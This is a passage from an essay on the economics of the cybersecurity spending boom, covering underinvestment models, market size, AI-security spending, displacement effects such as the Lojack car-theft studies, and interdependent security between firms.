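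A less obvious assumption is that the same spending reduces the firm's losses and the outsiders' losses in equal proportion. This is reasonable for a tool that keeps attackers out, but not for a backup system that gets the firm running again after an attack and does nothing for customers whose records were stolen. Suppose a $150,000 backup system halves the firm's own losses from a breach. Preventing breaches is now worth less to the firm, so it cuts its spending on prevention from $216,000 to $124,000. Its total security spending rises by 27 percent, to $274,000, and it is $35,000 better off overall. But breaches are now more likely, so the outsiders' expected loss rises from $2.85 million to $4.02 million.

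The basic model also ignores that attackers change their plans when defenders do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) examines what happens if each side chooses its best response to the other. It finds that the defender's best level of spending is generally well above the amount in the Gordon–Loeb model. Some of today's boom could therefore be a sensible response to more capable attackers, even though it doesn't account for the harm to outsiders.

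In Varian's own version of such a contest, spending is highest where defense is going badly, so high spending here too shouldn't be read as a sign of safety. If defense costs less relative to what the defender stands to lose than attack costs relative to what the attacker stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter an attack. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to spend as much as possible, and the attacker puts in enough effort to keep the defender's spending at that level.

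The most vulnerable organizations don't necessarily spend the most, either. The Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, notes that fixing medium vulnerabilities can offer a better return than fixing severe ones. The simple formula above doesn't show this, but another that Gordon and Loeb used does. In that formula, the first $100,000 of spending squares the probability of a breach. A firm with a 50 percent chance of a breach cuts it to 25 percent, while one with a 95 percent chance cuts it only to about 90 percent. If a breach would cost $2 million, the first firm saves $500,000 on average. The second saves only $95,000, less than it spent, so it would be rational for that firm not to spend the money. If outsiders depend on the second firm, its decision leaves them in serious danger, and more sales to moderately vulnerable firms won't help them.

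Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. They derived this ceiling for two families of breach functions, and in the simple version used here it is 25 percent. But suppose a firm with an expected loss of $1 million can replace its old machines one at a time, and each dollar removes the same amount of risk until $900,000 has removed all of it. The firm should then spend the full $900,000, or 90 percent of its expected loss. Researchers have constructed other functions for which the best spending reaches 50 percent or even approaches 100 percent. The ceiling also applies only to the losses included in the calculation. If outsiders' losses are counted, the firm in the main example should spend 90 percent of its own expected loss, which is only 9 percent of everyone's. A company that spends 37 percent of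 its own expected loss may therefore still be spending far too little.

### Defenses outside the security budget

The models so far describe organizations protecting computers, but many people worried about underinvestment have broader defenses in mind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" in managing AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available. If they're right, society can't rely only on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment) or on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them. It also needs to withstand harm when those measures fail.

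Kapoor and colleagues made this argument while announcing a nonprofit that will study ways to improve resilience, so they have some interest in resilience being seen as neglected. They expect slow-moving organizations to limit how quickly AI changes society, which makes them less likely than many AI safety researchers to predict sudden catastrophe. One can therefore believe that resilience is underfunded without believing that superintelligent AI is about to arrive.

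In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people should deliberately speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, because the pursuit of profit won't reliably produce them. The ozone layer, for example, began to recover after governments agreed to limit the chemicals damaging it, and solar power became cheap partly because governments and companies paid for years of research. Buterin calls this approach d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration.

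Buterin returned to the idea in *d/acc* (2025) and connected it more closely to public goods. A defense that nobody controls is often hard to sell, because a company needs control to charge for it. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which open instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine, while air filters, cheap virus detectors and masks slow the spread. Only 60 percent of people need to follow the basic advice for the outbreak to die out. The vaccine design is a best-shot defense, and the masks and filters are closer to total effort. A company could sell the filters and masks, but part of the benefit each buyer pays for would go to strangers.

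According to Buterin's *d/acc*, technologies for surviving disasters often overlap with those that improve ordinary life. Cheap medical imaging and solar panels with batteries serve both purposes. Buterin doesn't claim that the market never pays for such technologies, and optimists can fairly add that customers will fund much of this research for its everyday uses. The worry then applies mainly to defenses with little value until something goes wrong.

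Donors can miss important work too, because the right projects are hard to find even when someone is willing to pay. Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, in which a project's share of a common pot depends heavily on how many people donate to it. Critics said it became a popularity contest, and Buterin accepts that it favored visible applications over the obscure software they depend on. Committees of experts reduced that problem but favored projects whose leaders knew the experts. People are also bad at judging value on a large scale. In one study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Buterin's latest proposal therefore asks judges only to compare two projects' contributions to a particular result, then uses AI models to extend those judgments to thousands of others.

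Buterin also suggests increasing private demand by making owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm would then count some of the outsiders' losses when deciding how much to spend on security. Varian's analysis suggests that the right liability rule depends on the type of defense. For a total-effort defense, it works to make the member who can reduce the risk most cheaply pay for the others' losses. For a weakest-link defense, making members pay for any harm isn't enough in general, and courts would need to set a standard of care and hold those who fall below it liable.

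Liability would also not cover some of the most dangerous actors. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He also takes seriously AI safety researchers' objection that new defenses may take decades to build, while dangerous AI may arrive within a few years. If they are right, even generous funding could come too late for some defenses, and the money would be better spent on work that can be finished quickly.

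## How large the boom is and what the money buys

Gartner expects organizations and consumers to spend $247.5 billion on security products and services in 2026, about 45 percent more than in 2023. Only about 1 percent of that total pays for tools that protect AI systems. Surveys of security chiefs mostly find slower growth in their budgets. Nearly everything these chiefs buy is excludable, meaning that sellers can withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay.

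### Customers, investors and acquirers

News about the boom often mixes three kinds of spending. End-user spending is what customers pay for security products and services. Financing is what venture capitalists and other investors put into the companies that sell them. Acquisition spending is what buyers pay to own those companies. Adding them up would count some protection twice, because investors fund a product's development and customers then pay for that development again through the product's price.

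The end-user figures below are from Gartner's forecasts. The others are from Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) and, for July 2026, its *Cybersecurity Monthly Market Review* (2026). Momentum Cyber is an investment bank that advises on security deals, so it benefits when investors think the market is busy.

| Year | End-user spending | Financing of security companies | Acquisitions of security companies |
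|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $170 billion (estimate) | About $12 billion | $48.0 billion |
| 2024 | $193 billion | About $14 billion | $25.9 billion |
| 2025 | $213 billion (July 2025 forecast), later about $218 billion | About $21 billion | $96.1 billion |
| 2026 | $247.5 billion (forecast) | $10.0 billion by the end of July | $10.4 billion by the end of July |

Gartner revises its end-user figures often. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) put spending at $193 billion for 2024 and $213 billion for 2025, and expected $240 billion for 2026. Two months later, *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) raised the 2026 figure to $244 billion. The $247.5 billion forecast dates from September 2026. Gartner sells the full document to clients, and Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast* draws on its data. The new forecast has spending growing 13.6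 percent in 2026, which implies about $218 billion for 2025. Comparing the new 2026 figure with the old $213 billion overstates growth at 16 percent.

The 2023 figure needs a similar adjustment. Gartner (2024) put spending at $162.1 billion in 2023 and $183.9 billion in 2024. Gartner later raised the 2024 figure by about 5 percent, and raising the 2023 figure by the same proportion gives roughly $170 billion. Gartner (2023) gave a higher figure for 2023, $188.1 billion, but published it under the heading "security and risk management" with a forecast of $215 billion for 2024. Comparing that $188.1 billion with the later $193 billion for 2024 would make it look as if the market had barely grown.

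Growth of 45 percent in three years is a boom by most standards, but customers are spending more on all kinds of technology. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide IT spending would rise 14.2 percent in 2026, to $6.37 trillion. Security would make up just under 4 percent of the total that year and grow slightly more slowly than the rest. Much of the boom may therefore come from companies having more computers, software and AI agents to protect.

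Acquisition totals depend heavily on a few deals. Vestbee describes two, Google's $32 billion bid for the cloud security company Wiz and Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, which together equal almost 60 percent of the 2025 total. In the first half of 2026 the value of acquisitions fell to $9.1 billion from $38.3 billion a year earlier, according to Momentum Cyber, even though the number of deals reached a record 219. If the Wiz deal is excluded from the 2025 figure, the value rose by about 45 percent.

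Analysts also disagree about what to include. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Momentum Cyber's original total for 2025 as $102 billion, while Kroll's *Cybersecurity M&A Industry Insights* (2026) counted $78.8 billion for the record year. The difference hardly matters for the underinvestment question, because paying Wiz's shareholders, as Google does, doesn't directly make anyone's computers safer. The price may encourage other founders to start security companies, but any benefit comes later and depends on what they build.

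### Where investors are putting their money

Momentum Cyber's financing totals include more than venture capital. The annual figures for 2023 to 2025 are sums of rounded quarterly amounts, so they could be off by a billion dollars or two. DigitalToday reported the bank's earlier count for 2025 as $18 billion. The recruiter Pinpoint Search Group, cited by Vestbee, put venture capital alone at $9.5 billion in 2024 and $13.97 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was 47 percent higher than the year before but still well below the 2021 peak of $20.6 billion.

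Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary even more. Momentum Cyber counted $7.5 billion. Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups, counted $10.6 billion (*So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding*, 2026). Its figure for the second quarter was down about 30 percent from a year before. S&P Global's count was higher, at $22.3 billion, because it included private equity (Benzinga, *Cybersecurity Deals Fall 28% as Investment Climbs to $22.3 Billion*, 2026). All three are small beside the $412.7 billion of venture capital that US companies across all industries raised in the same six months (Axios, 2026).

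A few companies receive much of the money. In 2025, 30 funding rounds of more than $100 million made up 8 percent of the deals Pinpoint counted and 49 percent of the dollars. S&P found that investment rose 3.8 percent in the first half of 2026 while the number of deals fell 28 percent.

The youngest companies have not shared in the growth. Security seed deals, usually a start-up's first substantial funding from investors, fell slightly in the second quarter of 2026 and again in the third. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, notes that seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years. DataTribe, the investment firm that compiled the figures, thinks the fall in security deals could be ordinary variation. Two small declines are weak evidence that the boom is ending, but they show that growth in total funding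 doesn't always bring more new companies.

AI security companies' share of those seed deals rose from close to a quarter in the second quarter to more than a third in the third quarter, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). Most of these companies were building ways to secure AI agents. Larger companies are also buying such start-ups. Momentum Cyber (2026) counted 29 acquisitions in AI security in the first half of 2026, compared with 10 in all of 2025.

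AI security companies also raised about $3 billion, or 40 percent of the first-half financing that Momentum Cyber counted. That is more than Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in all of 2026. The comparison is loose, because Momentum Cyber's category includes both companies that protect AI systems and companies such as Tenex, which uses AI agents to run security operations. Still, investors are paying for sales they expect in the future, so the amount they invest is a poor measure of how much protection anyone has today.

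### How much goes to AI tools

Gartner divides the market for securing AI, which excludes tools that use AI to protect computers, as follows:

| Product | Purpose | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protects software built on AI models | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | Monitors and limits how employees use AI | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | Keep track of AI systems and the rules that apply to them | $275 million | $462 million |
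| AI gateways | Control traffic between AI models and other software | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

The market is growing by 83 percent in 2026 and is forecast to grow by 69 percent in 2027, but from a small base. It makes up 1.1 percent of all end-user security spending in 2026 and a forecast 1.7 percent in 2027. It accounts for only about $1.3 billion of the roughly $30 billion that customers are adding to their security spending in 2026. Almost half of the market's spending falls under "other," so the named products cover only part of what customers are buying.

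Software Strategies Blog reports that the research company IDC expects spending on securing AI to reach $58.3 billion in 2027, 12 times Gartner's figure. The blog suggests that IDC may be including security products that use AI, which would mean the two companies are measuring different markets.

Products that use AI to protect computers make up a much larger market. Gartner expects products and services with AI built in to account for 20 percent of security spending in 2026, or about $49 billion, and 57 percent by 2030. But Gartner calls this "not additive spending." If a company renews its $100,000 antivirus contract after the vendor adds an AI model, the whole $100,000 can move into the AI category without the company spending another dollar. The customer may get better protection for the same money, but the size of the category doesn't measure that.

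### Why budgets seem to lag behind the market

IANS surveys security chiefs each year with Artico Search, a recruiter. In 2025 the average budget of the 587 respondents grew 4 percent, down from 8 percent in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025). *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports growth of 5 percent in 2026. Gartner's figures imply faster growth, about 13 percent in 2025 and nearly 14 percent in 2026.

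About seven in ten of the security chiefs in the 2026 survey named AI as a priority for new money. Muncaster reports that 51 percent also named automating security operations and 39 percent named access controls, so respondents could evidently choose more than one priority. The answers don't show how much of the new money AI will receive.

Vendors' accounts suggest that Gartner is right about demand. Software Strategies Blog examined the latest quarterly results of 17 listed security companies and found median revenue growth of 17.3 percent. Some of that growth came from acquisitions, and fast-growing companies are more likely to be listed. But the 17 companies account for about 23 percent of the market as Gartner measures it, so their sales growth is still meaningful evidence of demand.

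Reallocation has the best evidence behind it. Gartner counts what vendors sell and leaves out the salaries of a company's own security staff, which IANS includes. In the IANS surveys, software rose from 29 percent of the average budget in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026, while staff slipped from 39 to 37 percent. Applied to a company whose budget grew from $100 to $105, those shares give:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
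|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $29.00 | $36.75 | +27% |
| Staff | $39.00 | $38.85 | Almost none |
| Everything else | $32.00 | $29.40 | −8% |
| Total | $100.00 | $105.00 | +5% |

A software vendor's sales to this company would rise by more than a quarter, although the company's total security spending rose only 5 percent. The calculation is rough, because IANS surveyed different people in the two years, but it fits its researchers' view, reported by IT Brew (2025), that money was more likely to go to tools than to people.

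Reallocation explains only part of the gap. Excluding staff, the company's spending rises from $61 to about $66, or 8 percent, well below Gartner's 13.6 percent.

Some of the remaining gap could come from how the two firms calculate growth. Gartner adds up dollars, so a bank with a $30 million security budget counts 30 times as much as a company with a $1 million budget. An ordinary average of companies' growth rates counts them equally. Suppose nine companies keep their budgets at $1 million while a tenth raises its budget from $30 million to $34.5 million. Average growth is 1.5 percent, but total spending grows 11.5 percent. Muncaster reports that the median budget in the 2026 survey did not grow, so a minority of companies must account for much of the 5 percent average. The surveys don't show that these companies had the largest budgets.

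There is some evidence that very large buyers contribute to the growth in sales. Gartner attributes part of the growth in firewall sales to demand from AI data centers, whose owners may spend enormous sums without much effect on the results of a survey of 500 security chiefs. Three of the 17 listed vendors took 61 percent of the group's new revenue, but that revenue could have come from many small customers.

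Survey results also depend on who responds. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 cybersecurity leaders worldwide and found that spending grew 12 percent in 2025, close to Gartner's figure and three times the IANS average. Results conflict even within retail and hospitality. IANS found that budgets there were among the slowest to grow in 2025, but a survey by the sector's own security association found that members' security spending rose from 0.57 to 0.75 percent of revenue, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

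Location is a less convincing explanation. Muncaster describes the 2026 IANS respondents as American, while Gartner covers the world, but Gartner expects US spending to grow about 12 percent in 2027, in line with the worldwide rate. Exchange rates explain a little more, since holding them constant lowers Gartner's 2026 growth from 13.6 to 12.7 percent.

Higher prices probably account for some of the market's growth, though none of these surveys measured how much. BCG found that established vendors are asking customers to pay more for AI features, and Gartner says firewall makers are passing on the rising cost of memory chips. Higher prices would raise both vendors' sales and customers' bills, so they don't directly explain why the two grow at different rates. But they mean part of the extra spending buys no extra protection. A company with a fixed budget may also have to cut staff or training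 to renew the same software.

### Plans for 2027 and what buyers get

The Andreessen Horowitz survey results are more optimistic than those from IANS, with 87 of 100 security chiefs expecting to spend more. Zhang and Colby asked about plans for 2027 at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most of the extra money would go to tools, and the seven most popular projects all involved AI. Nearly half of respondents expected to hire more staff, and only 4 percent expected to cut staff.

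The survey comes from an investor that profits from rising demand, and it excluded smaller companies. It measured respondents' expectations but didn't establish how much more they would spend, so the 87 percent who expected an increase could represent average growth of 3 percent or 30 percent. Respondents also had to recall their 2026 priorities, which makes the apparent shift toward AI less reliable than a comparison of two annual surveys would be.

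In a survey by the research company Forrester, described by Software Strategies Blog, 55 percent of security decision-makers expected their 2026 budgets to rise by at least 5 percent. When IANS asked in 2026, 55 percent reported flat or smaller budgets, so at most 45 percent had any increase. The two firms surveyed different people, but the contrast is a reason to discount buyers' forecasts of their own spending.

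The evidence is mixed on whether AI tools give buyers more protection per dollar. According to Software Strategies Blog's summary of Gartner research on 13 uses of AI in security, only 39 percent of security chiefs reported a significant return on their investment, and 55 percent said vendors' exaggerated promises had led to costly rework.

BCG's survey found more encouraging results. Companies with more AI controls, such as monitoring of AI agents, were far less likely to report serious harm from data leaks or attacks on their AI systems. But the survey can't establish that the controls prevented the harm, because well-run companies may both adopt more controls and suffer fewer attacks for other reasons. Adoption is also low. Only 23 percent of respondents monitored or logged their agents' activity, and fewer than 20 percent had tools to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides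 instructions in text that an AI system reads.

### Who can benefit without paying

The underinvestment argument predicts that sales will grow fastest where buyers can keep the benefit. A product is excludable if the seller can prevent organizations that haven't paid from getting the same protection for their own systems, even if others also gain something because the buyer is harder to attack.

The table applies this rule to categories that make up about 80 percent of Gartner's total for 2026. Some amounts are calculated from the 2027 forecasts and growth rates that Software Strategies Blog reports.

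| Category | 2026 spending | Can the seller withhold the protection? | Closest type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed security services | $32.3 billion | Yes | Private, since analysts' time is limited |
| Professional services | $31.8 billion | Yes, with exceptions | Private |
| Consulting | $29.4 billion | Yes | Private |
| Identity and access management | $23.5 billion | Yes | Club |
| Protection for laptops, servers and other devices | $20.9 billion | Yes | Club |
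| Firewall equipment | $19.3 billion | Yes | Private |
| Cloud security | $16.6 billion | Yes | Club |
| Application security | $9.7 billion | Yes, but buyers can share what they find | Doubtful |
| Consumer security software | $9.0 billion | Yes | Club |
| Threat intelligence | $3.1 billion | Only until someone publishes it | Doubtful |
| Tools that protect AI systems | $2.8 billion | Yes | Club |

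The table classifies most software as a club good. A firewall is a physical box that only one network can use at a time, but the updates its maker sends to all subscribers are closer to a club good.

It is unclear whether spending on application security protects anyone besides the buyer. These products can find flaws in open-source components that thousands of other organizations use, but the buyer might repair only its own copy instead of sending the repair to the project. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities, and that their planned spending on monitoring how employees use AI is also rising. The spending on detection could help far more people than the spending on monitoring if the companies share their repairs.

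Threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods, starts out as a club good, but a vendor can't do much to stop it from spreading once a customer passes it on. Vendors also publish some findings to attract customers. By the time the information gets out, attackers may have moved to new addresses, so subscribers are often paying mainly to get it early.

Some spending on professional services could go to public goods. If a bank hires a contractor to repair an open-source program and release the repair, Gartner's total doesn't separate that payment from one for installing the bank's own security software.

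Even if all the spending in the two doubtful categories paid for repairs and information that everyone could use, it would be only about 5 percent of Gartner's total. This is good evidence against treating the whole $247.5 billion as money for shared defense, but weaker evidence that companies neglect shared defense, because sales figures leave out most of that work. For example, they exclude donations to a coalition for open-source security and the time an employee spends repairing open-source software.

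### Large and small budgets

Jones reports that security budgets in the 2026 IANS survey ranged from about $1 million at companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. The table shows what the IANS averages for staff and software would mean for a company at each of those revenue levels, using the $100,000 security tool from the earlier example:

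| | Revenue of $100 million | Revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Security budget | $1 million | $30 million |
| Budget as a share of revenue | 1% | 0.3% |
| Staff, at 37% of the budget | $370,000 | $11.1 million |
| Software, at 35% of the budget | $350,000 | $10.5 million |
| Share of the software budget needed for a $100,000 tool | 29% | 1% |

The smaller company spends over three times as large a share of its revenue on security but has one-thirtieth as much money to spend. Watching its network around the clock would take at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. Its $370,000 for staff would pay them an average of only $74,000 each and leave nothing to hire anyone for other work. Sharing an outside firm's analysts with other customers is much cheaper, which helps explain why managed services are such a large category. Small companies therefore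 probably divide their budgets differently from the average.

Vendors often charge by the number of employees or devices, so the smaller company might pay much less than $100,000 for the same tool. But some costs don't fall with company size, because someone still has to choose the product, connect it to the company's other systems and respond when it finds something.

Companies also differ in their access to new money. Muncaster reports that 71 percent of venture-backed companies increased their security budgets in 2026, most often by more than 10 percent, compared with 52 percent of publicly listed companies. A start-up that has just raised money may therefore be able to expand its defenses when an older company of the same size cannot.

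The gap is probably wider than the IANS figures show, because the survey covers only organizations with a security executive. It leaves out the small manufacturer whose office manager also looks after the computers, as well as many hospitals, water utilities and local governments that have no security executive either.

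## Whether one buyer's protection makes others safer

A hospital with no security executive could still benefit from the boom if other organizations' purchases put attackers out of business. The market would then be supplying some public good by accident. But the hospital could also lose if attackers who give up on a well-defended company turn to it instead. In that case, adding up each buyer's gains would overstate the gain to society.

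### How protection spreads risk or removes it

Suppose a criminal group has time to attack two of ten similar clinics each month, and a successful attack costs a clinic $1 million. Each clinic has a 20 percent chance of an attack and expects to lose $200,000 a month. One clinic then buys a tool that stops half of all attacks, and the group can see from outside that the clinic has it. The group picks its two targets from the other nine, whose chance of an attack rises to about 22 percent. The buyer saves $200,000 a month, and the other nine together lose $200,000 more, an effect economists call displacement.

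If all ten clinics buy the tool, the group has no easier target. It still attacks two clinics a month, but half the attacks fail, so total expected losses fall from $2 million to $1 million. Visible protection therefore has some value to society, but each clinic saves only half as much as the first buyer did.

Hidden protection can also make clinics that didn't buy it safer. Suppose a group of attackers is considering ten clinics, one of which has a tool that catches every attack on it, and the group can't tell which one. An attack costs $10,000 to mount and earns $50,000 if it succeeds. If the tool catches the group, it has to replace software and servers worth $400,000. An attack on a clinic chosen at random therefore brings in $45,000 on average and costs $50,000, so the group leaves all ten alone, and nine-tenths of the benefit goes to clinics that bought nothing.

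That result holds only if getting caught is expensive. If the group lost only $50,000 each time it was caught, it would still make $30,000 on the average attack and would keep attacking.

### Hidden transmitters and car theft

The best evidence that one buyer's protection helps others comes from cars. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so buying Lojack doesn't make the buyer's own car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in thefts that Lojack causes therefore benefits car owners in general.

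Ayres and Levitt found that every three Lojack transmitters in a central city prevented about one car theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They compared cities before and after Lojack arrived, which they could do because it reached Massachusetts in 1986 and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994. Their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

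Only about 2 percent of cars in a market had a Lojack transmitter after five years. *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, explains how so few could matter. If 3 percent of cars have a transmitter, an illegal workshop that takes apart 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one, and a workshop that takes apart 100 has a 95 percent chance. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led the police to 53 such workshops.

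Lojack buyers received less than 10 percent of its total benefit. A theft cost about $4,000 on average without Lojack and $1,000 with it, because the police recovered 95 percent of the cars that had it, compared with about 60 percent of stolen cars overall. By a rough calculation, if thieves take 3 percent of cars each year, the device saves its buyer about $90 a year. But each device also prevents about a third of a theft a year, which is worth about $1,300 to other owners. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more transmitter was as much as 15 times its cost. Some insurers offered discounts to owners who installed Lojack, but the discounts were far too small to make up the difference.

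Auto theft fell 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after Lojack was introduced, but Lojack probably didn't cause the whole decline. Crime was changing quickly in those years, and the cities that got Lojack already had more theft, about 18 stolen cars per 1,000 residents compared with 12 across all 57 cities. But rates of other crimes did not change much when Lojack was introduced, so a general fall in crime probably doesn't explain the decline.

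### The same device with its location advertised

NBER contrasts Lojack with barbed wire and deadbolts, which burglars can see and which may send them next door. An unusual deal in Mexico made it possible to test that effect with Lojack itself. Starting in 2001, Ford paid to install Lojack in selected new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves there knew which cars to avoid.

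Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The study compared each group of cars with its own earlier trend, because thefts might have moved from states with Lojack to states without it, which would have made a direct comparison between them misleading. The risk of theft fell 48 percent for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by about 22 a year, offsetting 18 percent of the reduction. Other models showed no clear increase, probably because many thieves were stealing to order for parts.

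So Lojack helped people in Boston who hadn't bought it but hurt some in Mexico, although total thefts still fell by about 97 a year. The size of the displacement is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of the thefts that Lojack prevented.

### When a neighbor's security changes what yours is worth

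An attacker who gets into one company's network can often use it to reach another. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied how this kind of risk affects each company's reasons to buy protection. They first modeled airlines, which can screen the bags they check in but may still load an unscreened bag from another airline, and then applied the model to computers.

Suppose two firms have connected networks. An unprotected firm has a 20 percent chance of a breach that starts on its own computers and costs it $1 million. It also has a 10 percent chance of passing a breach to the other firm, at the same cost. Protection costs $185,000 and stops breaches that start at home, but not those that arrive from a trusted partner. A second breach adds no further damage. These are Kunreuther and Heal's own numbers, multiplied by 1,000, and they give the following expected costs:

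| | Firm B buys protection | Firm B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A buys protection** | A: $185,000, B: $185,000 | A: $285,000, B: $200,000 |
| **Firm A doesn't** | A: $200,000, B: $285,000 | A: $280,000, B: $280,000 |

If B buys protection, A should too, because A's expected cost is $185,000 with protection and $200,000 without it. If B doesn't, A is better off without protection, because its expected cost is $285,000 with protection and $280,000 without it. Protection is worth less to A in that case because there is a 10 percent chance that B will infect it anyway, which cuts the value of stopping its own breaches from $200,000 to $180,000.

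It is therefore stable for both firms to buy protection or for neither to, although neither buying costs them $190,000 more in total. A firm that buys first loses $5,000 and saves its neighbor $80,000. Paying A slightly more than $5,000 to buy would be enough to get both firms protected, because B would then want to buy too. Once B did, A would be better off having bought even without the payment.

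Persuading one firm to buy leads the other to buy only within a narrow price range, between $180,000 and $200,000. Below $180,000, each firm buys regardless of what the other does. Between $200,000 and $280,000, neither buys, although both would be better off if both did. Persuading one at those prices does not persuade the other.

Large networks make the problem much worse. If ten firms share a network and each unprotected one has a 10 percent chance of infecting each of the others, a firm surrounded by unprotected neighbors will buy protection only if it costs less than about $77,000. With 50 firms, the limit is about $1,100. For ten airlines, the limit is still about $181,000, because a bomb can destroy only one plane, while a virus can copy itself to every computer it reaches.

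Kunreuther and Heal suggest several private ways to get firms to invest in protection. An industry association could bar members from connecting to anyone who lacks it. A single insurer that covered both firms could require both to buy protection and take $200,000 off each premium, which is more than the protection costs. Separate insurers couldn't do this as easily, because each would offer a discount of only $180,000 while the other firm remained unprotected.

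Displacement can also make companies copy their neighbors' purchases. In the Kunreuther–Heal model, A's purchase helps B and makes B's protection more valuable. In the clinic example, one clinic's purchase hurts the others, which then buy the tool to stop being the easiest target. Sales spread from firm to firm in both cases, so a boom could come from either. The difference matters because companies spend too little when their purchases help others and too much when their purchases hurt others, as *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) notes in its review of earlier work.

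### Evidence from computer security

Whether one buyer's protection makes others more or less safe should depend on how attackers choose their victims. *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) gives WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, as an example of a random attack. Protecting one computer from a program like that may stop it from spreading further, and doesn't divert it to another victim. But an attacker who studies possible victims and picks the best one can start an arms race, in which each company spends more to avoid being chosen.

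Attackers may prefer a well-protected target to a weaker one if it is worth more. Bono assumes that they compare targets by multiplying what each is worth by their chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking $10 million from a bank and a 60 percent chance of taking $100,000 from a clinic. The expected gain is $500,000 from the bank and $60,000 from the clinic. If the bank buys a tool that halves the attacker's chances, the expected gain from attacking it falls to $250,000, which is still more than the clinic's. An attacker who does move on will probably choose another bank.

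Surveys are loosely consistent with this. *The economics of cyber risk*, a research review by Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025), reports that attackers who target companies tend to prefer large ones. Among Italian firms with fewer than 50 employees, 19.5 percent reported at least one attack in the previous five years, compared with more than 30 percent of larger firms. Small firms may miss attacks or not report them, so the true difference could be smaller. The review also says that one company's strong security can make weaker companies in its supply chain more attractive to attackers, but the work it cites for this is theoretical.

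The evidence is better for a benefit that fails to spread. Banks hire "take-down" companies to remove phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to steal customers' passwords. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton collected six months of reports from several sources for *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). They noticed that take-down companies shared their lists with researchers but not with one another. A company could therefore know about a site imitating a rival's client and do nothing, while the rival did not know the site existed.

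Moore told Harvard Magazine (*Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*) that in more than a third of cases, the company responsible for removing a fake bank page didn't know about it. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, reports that such sites stayed up about five days longer as a result. When the company did find out, but later than its rival, the delay averaged two days. Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing between just two companies put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They called their model "rough and ready", so the delay figures are more reliable than the dollar estimate.

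The information already existed, and passing it on would have cost little. Antivirus companies had been sharing samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s, so competition alone doesn't prevent sharing. But Eric Olson, an executive at the security company Cyveillance, replied to the post that making the best companies give away their data would drive them out of the business. Moore and Clayton thought that the banks, as the paying customers, could insist on sharing. In that case, private demand could fix the problem, but buyers would have to ask for more than their own protection.

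Protecting one company against ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, could make others safer or less safe. A company with good backups can refuse to pay, and if enough companies refuse, ransomware becomes less profitable and everyone is safer. But attackers who can find out who has backups may concentrate on organizations without them. Victims have reasons to hide both attacks and payments, so it is hard to find out what happens in practice.

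Computer security has no evidence as convincing as the two Lojack studies. A similar test would need a tool that some companies got and similar companies did not, for reasons unrelated to their risk, and a reliable count of attacks on both groups.

### Default protection and early access

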